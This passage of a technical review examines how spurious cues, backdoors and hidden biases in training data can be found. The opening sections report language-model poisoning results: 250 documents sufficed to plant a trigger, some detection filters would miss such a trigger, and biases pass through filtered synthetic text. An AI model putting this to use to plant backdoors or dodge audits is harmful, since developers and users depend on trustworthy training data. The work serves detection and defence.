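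With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, while 100 were not enough. The models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether they were mixed with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

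This partly resembles Yang and colleagues' linear model, in which a cue's frequency makes little difference if the cue has almost no noise. A phrase that hardly occurs elsewhere has almost no noise. But the linear model also predicts that 100 documents would work about as well as 250, and they did not.

Souly and colleagues studied only a few simple behaviours, and more complex ones might need more examples. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The backdoors they planted in pretraining also did not survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, although they cite other work in which backdoors planted after pretraining did survive.

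If the number of examples needed for a model to learn a cue stays fixed while datasets grow, any score that divides by dataset size will eventually miss the cue. The table shows this for 250 examples that contain a trigger and share one label, in a dataset with two equally common labels. φ is the correlation coefficient that Zhang and colleagues used for image captions.

| Training examples | Prevalence in the class | φ | z |
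|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 0.16 | 15.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 15.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 0.016 | 15.8 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.005 | 15.8 |

Only z is unaffected by the size of the dataset. Larger datasets contain more phrases to test, which raises the corrected threshold for significance, but even with ten million candidates the threshold is about z = 6, and the trigger would still pass easily. However, the trigger would fall just short of a cut-off of 18 standard deviations, and the filter of He and colleagues would probably miss it at every size in the table.

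Counting runs into a different problem with pretraining text, which has no labels. An analyst would have to guess what the attacker wanted and pair each phrase with an outcome, such as gibberish or a switch to German. Examining the model can also be difficult. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a method that samples text from a suspect model in the hope that it has memorised its trigger. The trigger was obsessive talk about *Harry Potter*. Only one of 512 samples was related to it, and that sample would not have activated the backdoor.

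### Bias without a telltale word

Training text can also carry a bias that isn't visible in any of its words or phrases. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) told language models to treat a social stereotype, such as the idea that Muslims are dangerous, as fact, and had them write stories and code. They removed texts that mentioned the stereotyped group, first by keyword and then with a language model as judge. They then trained other models on the remaining texts and tested them on questions about people that gave too little information to answer, so the correct answer was always "unknown".

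The trained models chose the stereotyped answer more often. On a bias score with a maximum of 100, the average peak increase ranged across models from 16.4 to 25.2 points for stories and from 2.5 to 15.8 for code. Mathematics problems transmitted almost no bias (the largest increase was 2.5 points), perhaps because a correct solution leaves little freedom in what to write.

Filtering text by its content is unlikely to solve this. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that models trained on a teacher model's faithful paraphrases of other text acquired the teacher's preference for an animal. The effect was about as large when the text contradicted the preference (18.1 percentage points for dolphins) as when the text was unrelated to it (19.1 points). Counting favourable mentions of dolphins could therefore suggest the opposite of the preference the model learns.

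### Screening by log-probability shift

Cho and colleagues propose a test that an analyst can run before training. It uses a language model to measure how probable each text is, with and without the suspected bias placed in front of it as an instruction:

w = log p(response | prompt, suspected bias) − log p(response | prompt)

If the writer had that instruction, the response should become slightly more probable when the scoring model is also given it. The difference may be tiny for any one story, so the test averages w over the whole dataset.

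Any extra sentence changes these probabilities somewhat, so Cho and colleagues repeat the calculation with 20 harmless control sentences of the same form. For "Muslims are inherently violent and dangerous", one control is "Volcanoes are inherently powerful and unpredictable". They flag the dataset if the average shift for the suspected bias is more than three standard deviations above the mean of the controls.

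They tested datasets written by three models for each of four biases:

| Bias | Biased stories flagged | Biased code flagged | Neutral stories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Race | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Poverty | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gender | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| **Total** | **9 of 12** | **6 of 12** | **0 of 12** |

Cho and colleagues' results don't support their claim that detection follows the strength of the bias that the data transmit, with gender the weakest. Averaged over stories and code, the gender bias score rose by 13.5 points, more than race (9.5) or poverty (10.7). The test can miss a bias that a model has clearly learned. One model's score rose by 22.3 points after training on gender-biased stories, but that dataset's z was only 1.21.

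It is encouraging that there were no false alarms, but 12 datasets are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 22%, and none of the neutral datasets contained code. The scoring model also has to be the one that wrote the data. When Cho and colleagues scored with a different model, neutral datasets got z-scores as high as 6.15.

The main limitation is that the analyst has to name the bias in advance. Trying many possible biases brings back the multiple-testing problem. Each test has a theoretical false-alarm rate of just under 0.5%, so testing 1,000 possible biases would produce up to about five false alarms on a clean dataset.

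Averaging diluted the marching band, but it helps here because the bias is a faint signal in nearly every text. If only some of the texts are biased, averaging dilutes the bias too. For religion in one model's stories, z was 10.76 for the biased dataset and 1.29 for the neutral one. If the spread of the controls stayed the same, a mixture would need to be about 18% biased stories to reach a z of 3. Every dataset in the test was either biased throughout or neutral throughout.

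### Recovering a bias without naming it

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the instruction that best explains the data, so nobody has to name the bias first. They prove that, with unlimited unfiltered data, no other instruction fits better on average than the one the writer had. Trying every possible instruction is impossible, so their method, SALVE, first optimises a list of numbers that takes the instruction's place in the model's input. It then prompts the model to put these numbers into words and keeps the sentences that best fit the data.

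One test of SALVE used number sequences written by a model that had been instructed to love a particular animal. In 18 of 20 runs, the instruction SALVE recovered named the right animal. Seven other methods of searching for an instruction never named it, though an existing method that also asks the model for a description succeeded in 17 of 20. SALVE also recovered instructions describing flattery or malice from sets of human-readable answers chosen to encourage those traits.

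SALVE worked even on data from two Llama models that changed very little when trained on their own number sequences. Like the clock in the audio experiment, the trait was in the data but had little effect on the model. The recovered instructions can contain invented details, such as a warning about carbohydrates in one meant to describe flattery. Hu and colleagues note that a single instruction may capture only a dataset's most prominent effects. SALVE may therefore miss a trait carried by very few examples.

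Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for the trait in changes to a model's weights. They take several datasets written by the same teacher, fine-tune a separate copy of one base model on each, and record how the weights changed. A trait of the teacher should produce much the same change every time, while the skills needed for each task should vary. If Δ̄ is the average change and S is the matrix describing how the changes vary between datasets, their estimate of the trait's direction is

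S⁻¹Δ̄, rescaled to length 1

Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the parts of the average that differ most from one dataset to another.

They tested this on one 7-billion-parameter model with preferences for animals. For each task, they estimated the direction from nine other tasks and removed it from the model's weights. This suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the task. Exaggerating the direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a person could recognise the trait without knowing what to look for. The method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait, and someone has to judge what it means. It also relies on the trait being present in every dataset, so it would probably miss a trigger planted in just one.

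## Keywords drawn from a model's validation errors

An analyst can also look for shortcuts in the held-out images that a trained model gets wrong. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) automates this search for image classifiers with a method called Bias-to-Text (B2T).

### How B2T works

B2T takes one class at a time and separates the validation images that the classifier got wrong from those it got right. A captioning model describes each wrong image in a sentence, and a keyword extractor picks up to 20 words or short phrases from the captions. Some of these, such as "bird", fit every image in the class, so CLIP scores each keyword a:

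score(a) = average similarity of a to the wrong images − average similarity of a to the correct images

Similarity here is cosine similarity between CLIP embeddings. The published scores go as high as 7, but two cosines can differ by at most 2, so Kim and colleagues evidently multiplied the scores by 100.

A keyword that fits the misclassified and correctly classified images equally well scores about zero. A high-scoring keyword describes images the classifier gets wrong, so it often names the opposite of the cue. In CelebA, for example, a classifier that associates blond hair with women fails on blond men, and B2T returns "man".

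These are some of the keywords that B2T found:

| Dataset and class | Keyword | Score | Accuracy on images matching the keyword | Accuracy on the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond | man | 1.22 | 38.2% | 86.0% |
| Waterbirds, waterbird | forest | 2.12 | 61.5% | about 75% |
| Waterbirds, landbird | ocean | 3.41 | 44.4% | 89.9% |
| ImageNet, ant | flower | 1.03 | 20.9% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet, horizontal bar | playground | 5.09 | 9.5% | 70.8% |
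| ImageNet, stethoscope | baby | 1.23 | 24.4% | 69.1% |

The main text gives slightly different scores from the appendix, such as 1.06 for "man", but similar keywords. In the ImageNet examples, the classifier mistook ants on flowers for bees, horizontal bars in playgrounds for swings, and stethoscopes near babies for pacifiers. "Bee" scored highly for the class "fly" because some images labelled "fly" actually showed bees, so not every keyword pointed to a shortcut.

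B2T's output depends on the model, unlike a count of concepts in the data. Kim and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers with ones trained on the same images by the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which aims to improve accuracy on the worst-performing group. With that method, "man" disappeared from the CelebA keywords, and the score of "seagull" for landbirds fell from 3.10 to 1.85. Kim and colleagues also used the keywords to sort the training images into groups and retrained the classifier, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 62.6% to 90.7%, about the same as with the dataset's own group labels (89.9%). Păduraru and colleagues compared methods by adding the concepts each one found to CLIP's prompts. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 48.1% with B2T's keywords and 50.3% with BEE's.

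The ImageNet result is weaker evidence than it looks. Kim and colleagues ran B2T on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, using CLIP as a classifier without training it on ImageNet's labels. The keywords therefore describe associations that CLIP had picked up elsewhere, and B2T had about 1,300 images per class to search. An analyst auditing a model trained on ImageNet could not use the training images this way. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out that a deep network usually fits its training data so well that few errors are left to study. The analyst would have to use the validation set, which has 50 images per class.

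### What 50 images can miss

If a concept has prevalence q in a class, the probability that a random sample of 50 images contains no example of it is (1 − q)⁵⁰:

| Prevalence | Chance that none of the 50 images contains the concept |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 7.7% |
| 2% | 36.4% |
| 1% | 60.5% |
| 0.1% | 95.1% |

If a marching band appears in 1% of fire truck pictures, there is therefore about a 60% chance that none of the class's validation images contain one. Even if a band appeared, it would probably not cause an error, because the band and the truck are both evidence for the correct class.

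The counterexample needed to expose the shortcut, a band without a fire truck, may be much rarer. In the invented dataset, none of the 1,298,700 training images from other classes contains a marching band. If bands appeared in more than about 2.3 of every million such images, the chance of finding none would be below 5%. At that rate, the 49,950 validation images from other classes would contain 0.12 bands on average, and the chance of finding at least one would be about 11%. The rarer counterexamples are in the training data, the less likely validation data from the same source is to contain one.

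A single counterexample may not be enough either. A ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy gets about 12 of a class's 50 validation images wrong. If one of the 12 contains a marching band, and the band raises that image's similarity to the keyword by 0.1, the average rises by about 0.008. That gives a score of 0.8, just under the cut-off of 1.0 that Kim and colleagues used to choose keywords for grouping images. The rise is still about eight times what 13 bands added to the average over all fire trucks, but anything else that appears in just one of the 12 images could score as highly. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warns that searching for the groups with the worst performance turns up false discoveries because results on small groups are noisy.

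Waterbirds avoids these problems by design. Half of its 1,199 validation images are counterexamples. With the training set's mix, only about 60 would be, including about 14 waterbirds on land. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that blond men make up about 1% of the images in CelebA. At that rate, its validation set of 19,867 images would contain about 200 of them. B2T can therefore find a group that is a small share of the data if the validation set is large enough. Păduraru and colleagues accept that benchmarks like these two contain the necessary counterexamples, but argue that other datasets rarely do.

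The same difficulty arises in text. Before rewriting any examples, Ravuru and Srivastava test each cue on training examples that contain it but lack its usual label. They drop the cue if the model does not predict the usual label more often on these than on examples without the cue. This test cannot be run on a cue with a purity of 100%, because no such examples exist.

### A controlled test of rare errors

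In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tested how well methods that group a model's errors can find failures the researchers had created. They did not test B2T, which came later. They trained classifiers to detect squares in artificial images, but mislabelled every training image of a certain kind, such as those with both a square and a circle. The classifiers then failed on almost all new images of that kind. The researchers ran four error-grouping methods on correctly labelled test images and counted how many of these blind spots each one found.

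The methods found between 43% and 88% of the blind spots on average. In a similar experiment with photographs from MS-COCO, they found between 9% and 48%, even though the criterion for success was looser. Three of the four were worse at finding blind spots defined by more features, which occur in fewer images. On photographs, all four were worse at finding combinations such as "elephants with people" than single categories such as "zebras".

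This supports the view that rare failures are harder to find from errors, though the experiment does not isolate rarity. A blind spot defined by more features is also more complicated, which may make its images harder to group. Wrong labels also cause a different kind of failure than a spurious cue does, because they teach the classifier to give the wrong answer even when the images contain no misleading concept.

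### Testing an image classifier with sentences

An analyst who has no images of a marching band without a fire truck can still describe one in a sentence. In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) train a classifier on CLIP's image embeddings and test it on CLIP's embeddings of such sentences, a method they call DrML. For Waterbirds, they combine 200 species with four places to make 800 descriptions such as "a photo of a {species} in the {place}", and vary the wording of each with 80 templates.

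It isn't obvious that this should work, given the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings. Zhang and colleagues found that the difference between the embedding x of an image and the embedding y of its caption is roughly a fixed vector g, especially when averaged over a class. For a linear classifier with weights W, this gives

Wx ≈ Wy + Wg

The images all have about the same component along g, so it does not help distinguish the classes. Zhang and colleagues prove that if g is exactly constant and perpendicular to the directions in which images differ, a linear classifier trained with squared error and a penalty on large weights has Wg = 0. Such a classifier gives the same output for an image and its caption. In practice, they also subtract the average image embedding from each image and the average caption embedding from each caption, as SpLiCE does.

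The evaluation of DrML compared the accuracy it predicted from text with the accuracy on real images. Besides Waterbirds, the evaluation used a set of coloured shapes whose training images showed only orange triangles and green squares.

| Test group | Accuracy predicted from text | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| Green triangles | 16.4% | 6.2% |
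| Orange squares | 29.9% | 3.4% |
| Pink triangles | 50.4% | 98.6% |
| Red triangles | 56.5% | 99.5% |

The predictions for Waterbirds are close, and DrML correctly found that the shape classifier had learned to rely on colour. But Zhang and colleagues also count pink triangles as a correctly identified failure, although the classifier was right on 98.6% of the images. For colours the classifier had never seen, the text-based predictions wrongly indicated failure. Across the groups in each dataset, the correlation between text and image performance was 0.68 for Waterbirds, 0.72 for a set of faces and 0.79 for the shapes. These correlations are high enough to suggest which groups to check, but an analyst would still want some images to confirm the result.

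DrML doesn't need a counterexample in the validation set, so a cue can be rare without affecting the test itself. Its rarity still matters earlier, when someone decides which concepts to put in the sentences. Zhang and colleagues used the attributes already recorded for each dataset. They acknowledge that better attributes would reveal more errors, and compare the task to software testing, where nobody can write a general test without some knowledge of the program.

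Jiang and colleagues extended the approach to classifiers that were not built on CLIP. They trained a small network on unlabelled images to convert CLIP's embeddings into the classifier's features, and took candidate attributes from text that a language model wrote about the task. On CelebA, their method found "man" and "beard" for the blond class. It also returned some nonsensical words, which a person had to filter out.

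### C2B

*CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS* (Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) introduces C2B, a method for people who download a classifier and have no labelled data for its task. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, proposes possible biases, and C2B then finds real images to test them. The language model receives only a description of the task and the names of the classes. For each class, it proposes attributes and possible values for each. For "birdhouse", one attribute was context, with the values "in a garden", "near a door" and "near a window".

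The language model then writes a caption for each combination of class and value, and C2B retrieves 20 matching images, either from a collection of 12 million web images or through the Bing search engine. The bias score for a value is

accuracy on images with that value − average accuracy on images with the attribute's other values

One classifier scored higher on minibuses in daylight than at night, and another on rectangular birdhouses than on spherical ones.

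To evaluate C2B, Guimard and colleagues used CelebA's labelled attributes and ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's validation images with 16 factors such as orientation. They counted a factor as a real bias if accuracy with and without it differed by more than 5 percentage points. They then checked whether each method found these biases and identified their direction correctly. B2T had access to the labelled validation images, while C2B did not. The ImageNet-X figures below are for a ResNet-50.

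| Dataset | Method | Biases found with the right direction | Biases found with the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | B2T | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| CelebA | C2B, Bing | 12.3% | 6.9% |
| CelebA | C2B, image collection | 10.8% | 7.8% |
| ImageNet-X | B2T | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| ImageNet-X | C2B, Bing | 7.8% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet-X | C2B, image collection | 11.2% | 11.3% |

C2B matched more of the labelled biases than B2T did. On ImageNet-X, though, it got the direction of the bias right about as often as guessing would, and B2T did little better. Both methods may also have found real biases that the datasets do not label, so Guimard and colleagues also used a visual question-answering model to label the validation images for each proposed bias. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement with this model on CelebA was 0.22 to 0.25 for C2B, compared with 0.10 for B2T. On ImageNet-X it was 0.20 to 0.32 for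 C2B, compared with 0.19 to 0.20 for B2T.

Guimard and colleagues attribute the wrong directions largely to retrieval errors and the wide range of proposals. The small samples probably contribute too. In a sample of 20, each image changes the accuracy by 5 points, which is the threshold for reporting a bias. If a classifier's true accuracy is 75% for both values of an attribute, its measured accuracies on two samples of 20 will still differ by more than 5 points about 58% of the time. Retrieving several hundred images per caption would reduce this noise, if enough matching images exist.

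### Cues that nobody proposes

C2B tests only the biases that its language model proposes. Any other cue gets no caption, images or score, so it cannot appear in the results, however strongly the classifier relies on it. DrML likewise misses any concept that the analyst leaves out of the sentences. A language model might suggest "in a parade" for fire trucks, since fire trucks drive in parades, and some of the retrieved images might include a marching band. Nothing would lead it to suggest a pink background for Tony Blair, because it had no access to the training set with that photograph.

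Showing the language model some of the data would help. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a similar method for finding biases in language models' decisions. The method groups real inputs by meaning and has a language model propose concepts after reading representative examples from each group. It tests each concept on pairs of inputs that differ only in that concept, such as two loan applications identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. The proposals can reflect the particular dataset, but the representative examples are unlikely to include a concept that occurs in 13 of 1.3 million inputs.

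Another option is to let the results of one test guide the next. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an AI agent writes several hypotheses about a classifier's biases, runs experiments, and revises the hypotheses before testing again. An agent that began with "parade" could narrow the cause down to the band. It could discover the pink background cue only after trying an image that happened to have a pink background.

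## Watermarks found by examining a model's explanations

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a benchmark of 9,963 photographs for testing whether classifiers recognise twenty kinds of object. About a fifth of its horse photographs have a copyright tag near the lower left corner, because they come from the same horse-themed website. Researchers used the benchmark for years without noticing the tag, and an analyst listing possible biases for the class "horse" would have been unlikely to think of a copyright tag. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, came across it when they examined which pixels a classifier had used.

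The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older technique that compares small patches of an image with a fixed set of visual prototypes. It pools the results over the whole image and over seven smaller areas, so it can learn that something tends to appear in a particular corner. Its average precision on horses (how well it ranked images with horses above those without) was 80.45%, compared with 81.60% for a deep network. Averaged over all twenty classes, the Fisher vector model scored 59.99% and the deep network 72.12%. The tags were in both the training and the test photographs, so the test score could not reveal the shortcut.

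In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) edited images to confirm that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car, the Fisher vector model changed its prediction from "car" to "horse". Across the test set, it recognised a considerably larger share of horses with a tag than without.

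### How a heatmap divides up a prediction

Both groups used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method takes the classifier's score for a class and divides it among the inputs to the last layer, then among the inputs to the layer before, and so on back to the pixels. If input i contributes z_ij to unit j, and unit j has been assigned relevance R_j, input i receives

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

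where the inner sum runs over all the inputs to unit j. A unit with a relevance of 8 and two inputs that contribute 3 and 1 passes on 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' shares add up to the original score, apart from small corrections for numerical stability. Displayed as a picture, the shares form a heatmap. For tagged horse photographs, the Fisher vector model's heatmap was brightest at the tag, and the deep network's was brightest on the horse and rider.

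### Grouping heatmaps by similarity

Somebody still has to look at the heatmaps, and a dataset has as many as it has images. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore group them automatically, with a procedure they call SpRAy. They shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 × 20 cells and link it to the k heatmaps most similar to it, where k is about the logarithm of the number of images. If W is the table of links and D is a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's number of links, they compute the eigenvalues of

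L = D − W

in a normalised form. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Values close to zero, followed by a jump, indicate groups with only a few links between them.

This analysis sorted the Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other show-jumping scenery, tags in upright photographs, and tags in wide ones. The same analysis of the deep network's heatmaps, or of the photographs themselves, found a single group. The tag covers so few pixels that it barely affects how similar two photographs are, but it dominated the heatmaps of a model that relied on it.

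An average heatmap can hide a strategy that a model uses on only a few images. Bach and colleagues had already seen this one, though, as a bright lower left corner in the average for horses. Suppose that a corner makes up 2% of the picture and receives 50% of the relevance when it contains a tag and 1% when it does not. If 20% of the images have the tag, the corner's average share is 10.8%, which is easy to see. If only 1% have it, the average is about 1.5%, which is less than the corner's share of the picture and would be easy to miss.

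Grouping depends much less on how common the tag is. In a class of 1,300 images, each heatmap is linked to its 7 nearest neighbours. If 13 images have almost identical heatmaps, each has 12 close matches, so all 7 of its links can stay inside the group. A group of 7 or fewer can't separate completely, because each member has at most 6 others to link to. Expanding the class to 13,000 by adding images without the tag would dilute the average tenfold, but the number of neighbours would rise only to 9, so the smallest group that can separate would grow from 8 images to 10.

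This calculation assumes that the cue dominates the heatmap and always appears in the same place. SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, which is presumably why it grouped the tags in upright and wide photographs separately. A marching band can stand to the left of one fire truck and behind another, so the heatmaps of 13 such images might not be one another's nearest neighbours. The tag was also fairly common, so finding it isn't evidence that SpRAy would find a cue in 1% of a class.

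The better evidence for grouping comes from the aeroplane class. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through the deep network's heatmaps for all twenty classes and found nothing wrong with this one. SpRAy then isolated a group of aeroplane heatmaps that were bright along the top and bottom edges. The researchers had made the photographs square by copying the border pixels outwards, which usually produced plain blue strips in the aeroplane images. When they filled the space in other ways, the score for "aeroplane" fell. Counting concepts in the original photographs might have found blue sky but could not have found the strips, which existed only in the processed images given to the network.

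Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, adapt SpRAy to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, too many to compare their eigenvalues by eye. They score how cleanly each class's heatmaps separate into groups and examine the highest-scoring classes first. They expect natural artefacts to be harder to find than planted backdoors, because a natural artefact usually appears alongside the real object and so influences the prediction less than an attacker's trigger, which has to override the real content of the image.

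*Mark My Words* (2023) reports that Chinese watermarks in ImageNet, already known to affect the class "carton", also affect many other classes, and that all the networks studied were sensitive to them. Models fine-tuned from these networks could inherit the sensitivity.

### Salient ImageNet

A heatmap shows where the evidence was, but an analyst looking at a bright patch may not know whether the model responded to the ground, the water or the animal. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, work with individual units of a network instead. They use a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, since the units of such "robust" networks tend to respond to things that people can recognise. The last layer before the class scores has 2,048 units. For each class, they rank the units by

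importance = average activation on images assigned to the class × weight of the unit for that class

and keep the top five. They deliberately ignore the model's errors, because a model can classify every image correctly by means of a spurious cue.

Paid workers then judged what each unit responded to, for five units in each of 232 classes. They saw the five images that activated the unit most, heatmaps of the active regions, and versions of the images altered to activate the unit more strongly. They decided whether the unit responded to the object itself, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each of the 1,160 units, making 5,800 judgements in total. For 160 units, in 93 of the classes, the majority considered the unit spurious. All five units were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

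To test whether ordinary networks used these cues, Singla and Feizi added noise to the corresponding regions. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of training images of drakes (male ducks) correctly. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the dataset to all 1,000 classes and tested 42 models. CLIP models used without further training were among those highly susceptible to spurious cues.

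Singla and Feizi's results also suggest roughly how common their cues were. For each spurious unit, they took the 65 training images from the class that activated it most, about 5% of the class, and asked workers to compare the top five with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 units, most workers said that both sets showed the same thing, so nearly all of these cues seem to have appeared in at least about 5% of their class's images.

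The importance score averages over the class, as SpLiCE does, which makes rarer cues hard to find. A unit that responded only to marching bands would probably not make the top five for fire trucks. Singla and Feizi found more spurious units in fourth and fifth place than at higher ranks, and suggest that a thorough search may need to include units beyond the top five.

### Bird feeders and hummingbirds

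In ImageNet's hummingbird class, 15% of the training images show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. The five units with the highest importance scores did not reveal the feeder, because several of them responded to much the same images. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found it by looking for differences between images of the same class.

They also start from the last layer before the class scores in a robust network. For an image x, they multiply each unit's activation by its weight for the class, which gives a list of contributions ψ(x). They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions v₁, v₂, … along which these lists vary most within the class. Each direction adds

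α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × (v_l · (ψ(x) − average ψ))

to the class score, and the score is the sum of all the α values plus a constant. An analyst can therefore read off how much a feeder component adds to the hummingbird score of any image.

A cue present in a minority of images is easier to detect from the variance of a component's response than from its average. Suppose a component responds with strength a in a share q of the images and not at all in the rest. Its average is qa, and its variance is q(1 − q)a². A cue in 1% of the images would need to be 15 times as strong as a cue in 15% to match its average, but only about 3.6 times as strong to match its variance. Something present in every image, such as the bird itself, adds little to the variance even though it contributes a great deal to the average.

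Neuhaus and colleagues keep the 128 components with the most variance. For each one, they alter a plain grey image to raise α. They then select the ten components whose altered images the network most confidently assigns to the class. This selection measures whether a feature can trigger the class by itself, so it does not depend on how common the feature is in the dataset. A person then examines each selected component's altered image, the five training images with the highest α, and heatmaps. The component counts as spurious if all of these mainly show something other than the class object.

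The inspection took one researcher about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000. A second person checked the 337 components marked as spurious and kept 322, in 233 classes. By Neuhaus and colleagues' count, the Salient ImageNet approach found 630 in 357 classes, but its looser definition did not require the cue to trigger the class on its own. BEE, described in the next section, replaces human inspection by automatically comparing a classifier's weights with words.

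The components also helped to find counterexamples, which were scarce in the validation data. Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the 9 million photographs in another collection, OpenImages, by α and searched the top results for images that had the cue but not the class object. When OpenImages had too few, as with hummingbird feeders, they searched Flickr. Four classifiers labelled feeders without birds "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". Some of the feeders labelled "hummingbird" had bees on them, even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

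For each of 100 cues, the researchers collected 75 images that show the cue but not the class object. They then measured how often a model gives a real example of the class a higher probability than one of these images. A model that ignored the cues would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. ConvNeXt-L, a standard network, scored 0.803 when trained on ImageNet alone and 0.910 when first trained on a larger version in which some of the cues, such as bird feeders, are separate classes. These scores don't show how often the cues would cause errors in ordinary use, because the researchers chose images that at least two of four classifiers had misclassified.

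The feeder is weak evidence against counting, because any of the scores described so far would rank it highly if the software could recognise a feeder. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, hummingbird feeders appear in no other class of the training set, so the cue has a purity of 100% and a support of roughly 200 images. Counting would probably also find the horse tag, although a captioning model might omit a small line of text in the corner of a photograph. In both cases, the model-based methods had the advantage of not needing the cue to be in a vocabulary first.

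### When the analyst does not know the cue

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would help someone who didn't know which spurious cue to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images in one class. They called a model "spurious" if adding the cue to images it had assigned to other classes moved more than 85% of them to the cue's class, and "normal" if fewer than 10% moved for every cue.

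They compared three kinds of explanation. The first kind is heatmaps, which four of the methods produce. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user defines with example images. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on the prediction for a given test image.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the models' heatmaps with one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. When the input contained the tag, heatmaps from models that relied on it scored from 0.47 to 0.88. But heatmaps from models that ignored the tag often marked it as well, with scores from 0.41 to 0.81. With the simplest method on the dog photographs, the score was 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for models that ignored it. A heatmap that highlights the tag is therefore not enough to show that a model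 uses it, which is why editing the horse and car photographs matters.

When the input had no tag, the heatmaps could not mark one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the spurious and normal models on such images and concluded that an analyst would not notice the defect. But three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is mostly weak similarity by their own scale, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. However, an analyst with only one model could not make that comparison, and the difference would not reveal the cue.

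TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for them specifically. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the results for spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. Influence functions ranked more tagged training images near the top for a spurious model, but only if the analyst started from a tagged test image.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They told one group about possible spurious cues and left the other uninformed. These are the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

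| Explanation shown | Normal model, uninformed | Spurious model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only informed participants who used TCAV rejected the spurious model. Heatmaps and TCAV made uninformed participants more cautious. These participants rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one, but their median rating of 3 meant they were undecided about it. A reply published the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task.

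Rarity did not cause the difficulty in these experiments. In the bone-age data, for example, the researchers put the hospital tag on every X-ray of the youngest group. The audio cues that Bolaños and colleagues planted were just as common, but their method found several of them without any hint because the clips it explained contained them. Lapuschkin and colleagues likewise explained images from the benchmark, a fifth of which had the tag. An explanation describes one prediction for one input, so it can expose a cue only if someone chooses an input that contains it.

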